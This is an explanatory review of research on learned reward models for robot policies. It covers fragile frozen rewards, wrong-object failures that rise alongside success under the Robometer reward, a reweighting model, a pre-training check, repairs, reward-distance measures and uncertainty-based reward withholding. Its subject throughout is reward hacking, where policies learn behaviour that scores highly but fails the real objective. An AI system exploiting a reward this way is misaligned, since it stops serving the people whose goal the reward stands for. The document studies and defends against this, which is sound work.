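The most direct check is to freeze the reward, train a new policy on it in simulation and see what the policy does. When a reward is learned from comparisons, a policy usually trains alongside it and supplies the attempts that people compare. Researchers had mostly judged the reward by how well that policy did. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) also trained new policies on the frozen reward from random starting points and measured their true reward.

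On Half Cheetah, the researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, with the number of comparisons fixed. More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. They suspect that a well-trained original policy produces mostly good attempts, so the reward learns little about the poor behaviour that every new policy starts with.

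They also used a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely entered the outer room, so the learned reward was largely arbitrary there and sometimes very high. As a result, some new policies earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original one, because the networks' falsely high scores partly cancelled out.

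The tasks were simple, the preferences were simulated, and the effect of longer training did not appear in the grid tests. But the result matters to anyone who wants to reuse a reward, because a good policy trained alongside the reward is weak evidence that the reward can train another policy.

### Success and wrong-object failures can rise together

Training a new policy reveals a bad reward only if someone measures the right outcome. *CriticHack* (Luo et al.) shows that the success rate alone can hide a serious problem. In its main task, a simulated robot must open a cabinet's middle drawer while the upper drawer is already partly open. A wrong-object failure occurs when the robot opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and doesn't complete the task.

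The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The researchers fine-tuned it on several rewards and tested the resulting policies on the same 512 starting conditions.

| Reward used for training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
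| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last figure has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so training on true completion raised success without a clear change in wrong-object failures. All five Robometer runs raised both success and wrong-object failures. The task, optimiser and training budget were the same throughout, so the reward must have caused the difference.

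The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm, in 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the initial policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion. All the training took place in simulation, so the trials show that the bad behaviour carries over to a real robot, but not whether training on a real robot would produce it.

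A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts that opened neither drawer far enough to count, which are easy to recognise. Against those, Robometer was right 91% of the time. Against the 72 wrong-object failures, it was right only 54% of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average:

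(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.85

Robometer had recognised the type of task but not which drawer the instruction named. When the researchers rescored the videos with an instruction to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher. With an unrelated instruction about picking up a cup, all the scores fell almost to zero. This fits the trouble Liu and colleagues found when the objects in an instruction changed.

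### Which outcomes training makes more common

Wrong-object failures became more common even though they scored slightly lower on average than successes. To explain this, Luo and colleagues use a standard model of training in which the policy maximises its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

E[r] − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the initial policy's distribution over attempts, π is the new one, KL measures how far apart they are, and β is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, r(ξ) − β log(π(ξ)/π₀(ξ)) has the same value for every attempt ξ, which gives

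π(ξ) = π₀(ξ) · exp(r(ξ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights the initial policy's attempts by exp(r/β). When β is large, optimisation is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The new share of an outcome c is then approximately

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all attempts)/β]

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if success scores higher.

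In the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies a mean of about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt scores exactly the mean for its class, the weights at 1/β = 1 are exp(0.64) = 1.90, exp(0.61) = 1.84 and exp(0.18) = 1.20. Multiplying each weight by its class's initial share and dividing by the sum of the products gives the second row of this table. The later rows use stronger optimisation.

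| 1/β | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial policy) | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 3 | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% | 2% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common as low-scoring failures become less common. The actual training runs followed a similar pattern. In a second drawer layout with a different initial policy, 302 of the other failures became successes after training on Robometer, and 189 became wrong-object failures.

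Real scores vary within each class, and the highest ones matter most under strong optimisation. In that second layout, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures. When the researchers optimised harder, using a policy restricted to 24 fixed noise patterns, success fell from 12 to 4 of 64 attempts in one run, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Gentler training slows the growth in wrong-object failures but does not stop it.

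The model is approximate because fine-tuning can create behaviour that the initial policy never showed. From the actual scores of the 512 initial attempts, it predicted that training the policy against Robometer would raise success by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Averaged over eight runs, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2.

### What competes with what

The overall mean is the right comparison for a wrong-object failure only if that failure can replace any other attempt. In the second task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube largely by its position, so the main alternative to stacking the decoy was stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was.

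Luo and colleagues made predictions for three arrangements before training:

- **Target first, near-red decoy second.** The decoy's stacks scored 0.67 on average and the target's 0.55, so the rule predicted more wrong-object stacks. They rose from 20% to 69%.
- **Target second, near-red decoy first.** The target's stacks now scored 0.73 and the decoy's about 0.52, so the rule predicted no increase. Wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero.
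- **Target first, with a near-red decoy in some attempts and a blue one in others.** Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube. The policy used the same position preference for both colours, and on average the target's position scored better. Wrong-object stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

These predictions are impressive, particularly the first two, where only the positions of the cubes differ. They also depend heavily on choosing the right comparison. In the second arrangement, the decoy's 0.52 was well above the mean of 0.34 for all attempts, so the drawer version of the rule would have raised a false alarm. The researchers knew which attempts competed because they had studied how the policy chose a cube, but someone working with an unfamiliar policy might not know this.

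### A check that takes one round of attempts

The rule leads to a check that requires no training:

1. Run the initial policy once in the new setting.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward.
4. Reject or repair the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

In the experiments, the check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Either a simulator or a person watching the videos can label the attempts. The check was correct in all nine main studies, and in seven the researchers made the prediction before training. However, the nine studies are closely related, since they cover two simulated tasks and seven used Robometer's success score, in two cases with modified images.

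Wrong-object failures were also unusually common from the start. The upper drawer was partly open, and half of the stacking policy's 48 demonstrations stacked the decoy. If only 1% of attempts failed this way, 120 attempts would contain about one example, too few to estimate a mean score. A tester could stage more examples to see how the reward scores them, but would still have to estimate how often the policy produces them.

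The same check should work for other kinds of failure. For the art class, the labels could be "packs the clay", "packs the toothbrush" and "packs nothing". If the robot mostly packs nothing at first, training on a reward that gives 0.8 for the clay and 0.6 for the toothbrush would probably make it pack each more often, even though the reward ranks them correctly. For carrying coffee, the tester could label successful deliveries by whether they pass over the laptop.

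The check can't detect failures that the initial policy never produces. The spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' study might not have appeared in a first round of attempts, because the policy found that behavior by searching for reward. So it makes sense to repeat the check on the policy's attempts during training, with labels that don't come from the reward.

### Changing the reward when it fails the check

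When training runs in simulation, Luo and colleagues repair the reward without labels. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, without moving the robot or the named objects. It then renders the images again, and Robometer scores the new images. If the robot opened the upper drawer but the instruction didn't name it, that drawer appears in its original position, so the attempt earns no credit for moving it.

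In the drawer task, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. Training on the edited images raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the wrong-object failure rate by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the resulting policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

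Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, reduced the robot's successes from 88 to 25. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer.

The repair has a drawback that the experiments didn't measure. If the robot knocks over a cup of coffee while packing the clay, the edited images will show the cup upright, so the reward can't penalise the spill. The repair could also cause problems when the robot has to move an unnamed object out of the way. Both the simulator and the real setting would need a separate penalty for side effects.

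Another option is to train a small classifier on labelled outcomes. For the second drawer layout, the researchers fitted one to 384 attempts, including some by policies trained on learned rewards. Training a policy with the classifier as its only reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, so Robometer added little to the classifier.

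Gumbsch and colleagues keep the reward model and change its instruction. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts from a few demonstrations and cuts each one off at every possible point, so that most of the resulting clips show an unfinished task. A second vision-language model sees examples of the reward model's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it scores higher on

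share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

The small weight makes false positives matter most. It also means that an instruction that rejects everything scores 1.00, while one that accepts every success and 2% of the failures scores only 0.99. To keep the search from settling on an instruction that rejects everything, the researchers run it several times and keep the best result. They report better policies than with other reward models that need few or no examples, including on a real robot that puts a lid on a pot. But all the failures in the tuning data are incomplete versions of successful attempts. The model can learn from them that picking up the nut isn't enough, but they include no examples of the right action on the wrong object.

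A reward model can also score successful attempts too low, which weakens the signal the policy needs to learn the task. In one example from *RoboReward*, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a robot 2 out of 5 for successfully opening a drawer.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A tester who has a trusted reward, for example in a simulator, can compare the learned reward with it directly. A plain correlation between the two can mislead because shaping changes the reward at every step without changing the best policy. EPIC, a measure that Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes the effect of shaping before comparing the rewards. To do this, it evaluates them on steps between randomly paired states. Many of these steps are physically impossible, such as a robot instantly crossing a room, so the learned reward was never trained on them and its scores for them are unreliable.

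Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose a measure called DARD that uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic steps. For a step from state s to s′ by action a, it replaces the reward with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

A is a random action, and the environment model predicts S′ as a state that could follow s, and S″ as one that could follow s′. If R contains a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s), every h cancels. (The last term can still pair states that don't quite follow one another, but they are much closer to real steps than EPIC's.) DARD then computes the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards and converts it to a distance:

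D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exact opposites.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on Reacher and on a task where an agent must avoid bouncing balls. They learned one reward by fitting the true reward's values with shaping added, and another from simulated preferences. The distances below are from the true reward, measured on steps generated by random actions.

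| Task and learned reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True reward earned by a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, fitted to values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |
| Bouncing balls, fitted to values | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls, learned from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC rates the worse reward as closer to the true reward, while DARD ranks the rewards correctly in both tasks. But a DARD difference of 0.014 goes with a collapse in performance in Reacher, and a difference of 0.082 goes with a small loss in the other task, so no single threshold could separate the rewards that are safe to train on from those that aren't.

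DARD also assumes that the environment will behave in much the same way after deployment, so it is a poor fit for a new robot body. EPIC avoids this assumption, but only by relying on scores for impossible steps. DARD works badly when neighbouring steps have nearly identical rewards. Wulfe and colleagues say this can happen with short time steps and a smooth reward, such as distance to the goal, and many robot tasks have both. They did not test DARD on camera images.

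The greatest obstacle to checking a learned reward in a home is that there is no true reward to compare it with. DARD could still measure how much two candidate rewards disagree, but a small distance might mean that they share the same mistake. The four-step check seems more useful for someone who can label the robot's attempts, because it shows which behaviour the reward would encourage.

### Withholding reward when the model is unsure

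Another safeguard is to give no reward when the score is uncertain. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that compares short clips of the robot's attempt with clips from one successful demonstration. The model finds the closest match and checks whether the similarity exceeds a threshold, which it sets by comparing the demonstration with itself. The robot gets a reward of 1 if the match passes this check and is further along the demonstration than any earlier match that passed, and 0 otherwise.

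In one comparison of a successful and a failed attempt at folding cloth, the failed attempt received 50% as much reward as the successful one. Without the confidence threshold, it received 189% as much. With the same rule of rewarding only new progress, Robometer gave the failed attempt 88% as much reward as the successful one. This example illustrates what the threshold can do, but it involves only one pair of attempts.

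The evidence from policy training is stronger. The researchers fine-tuned a policy on a real two-armed robot with each of three rewards, then tested it 30 times on each task. These are the numbers of successes after 90 practice attempts.

| Task | Before training | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
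| Pass an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the passing task, Robometer's detailed score was much less useful than a plain signal for success or failure. RARM did best on all four tasks, but it had a demonstration of each to compare with, so the threshold accounts for only part of its advantage. In separate simulated tests on two tasks, removing the threshold or making it too strict made the policies worse. Yang and colleagues expect RARM to be less reliable after large changes in the robot, camera or scene. They also note that repeated steps are difficult because similar images can belong to different stages.

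*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses no threshold and gradually reduces the weight of the reward when several value networks disagree about an action or when human ratings of it vary. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking (high scores for behaviour that fails the real objective) in grid worlds. The annotators were simulated, and the other tests used standard simulated walking and hopping tasks, so it is unclear how well the method would work with real people or camera images.

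The method assumes that larger errors in the reward come with greater uncertainty. This is plausible for the outer room in McKinney and colleagues' grid, where separate networks gave different arbitrary scores, but less plausible for the drawer task, where both Robometer and RoboReward gave high scores to failures involving the wrong object. When people's ratings vary because they want different things, reducing the reward's weight makes the robot less responsive to everyone's preferences.

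RARM's confidence also depends on visual similarity, so after a demonstration with a paintbrush, it might reward packing the toothbrush but not the clay.
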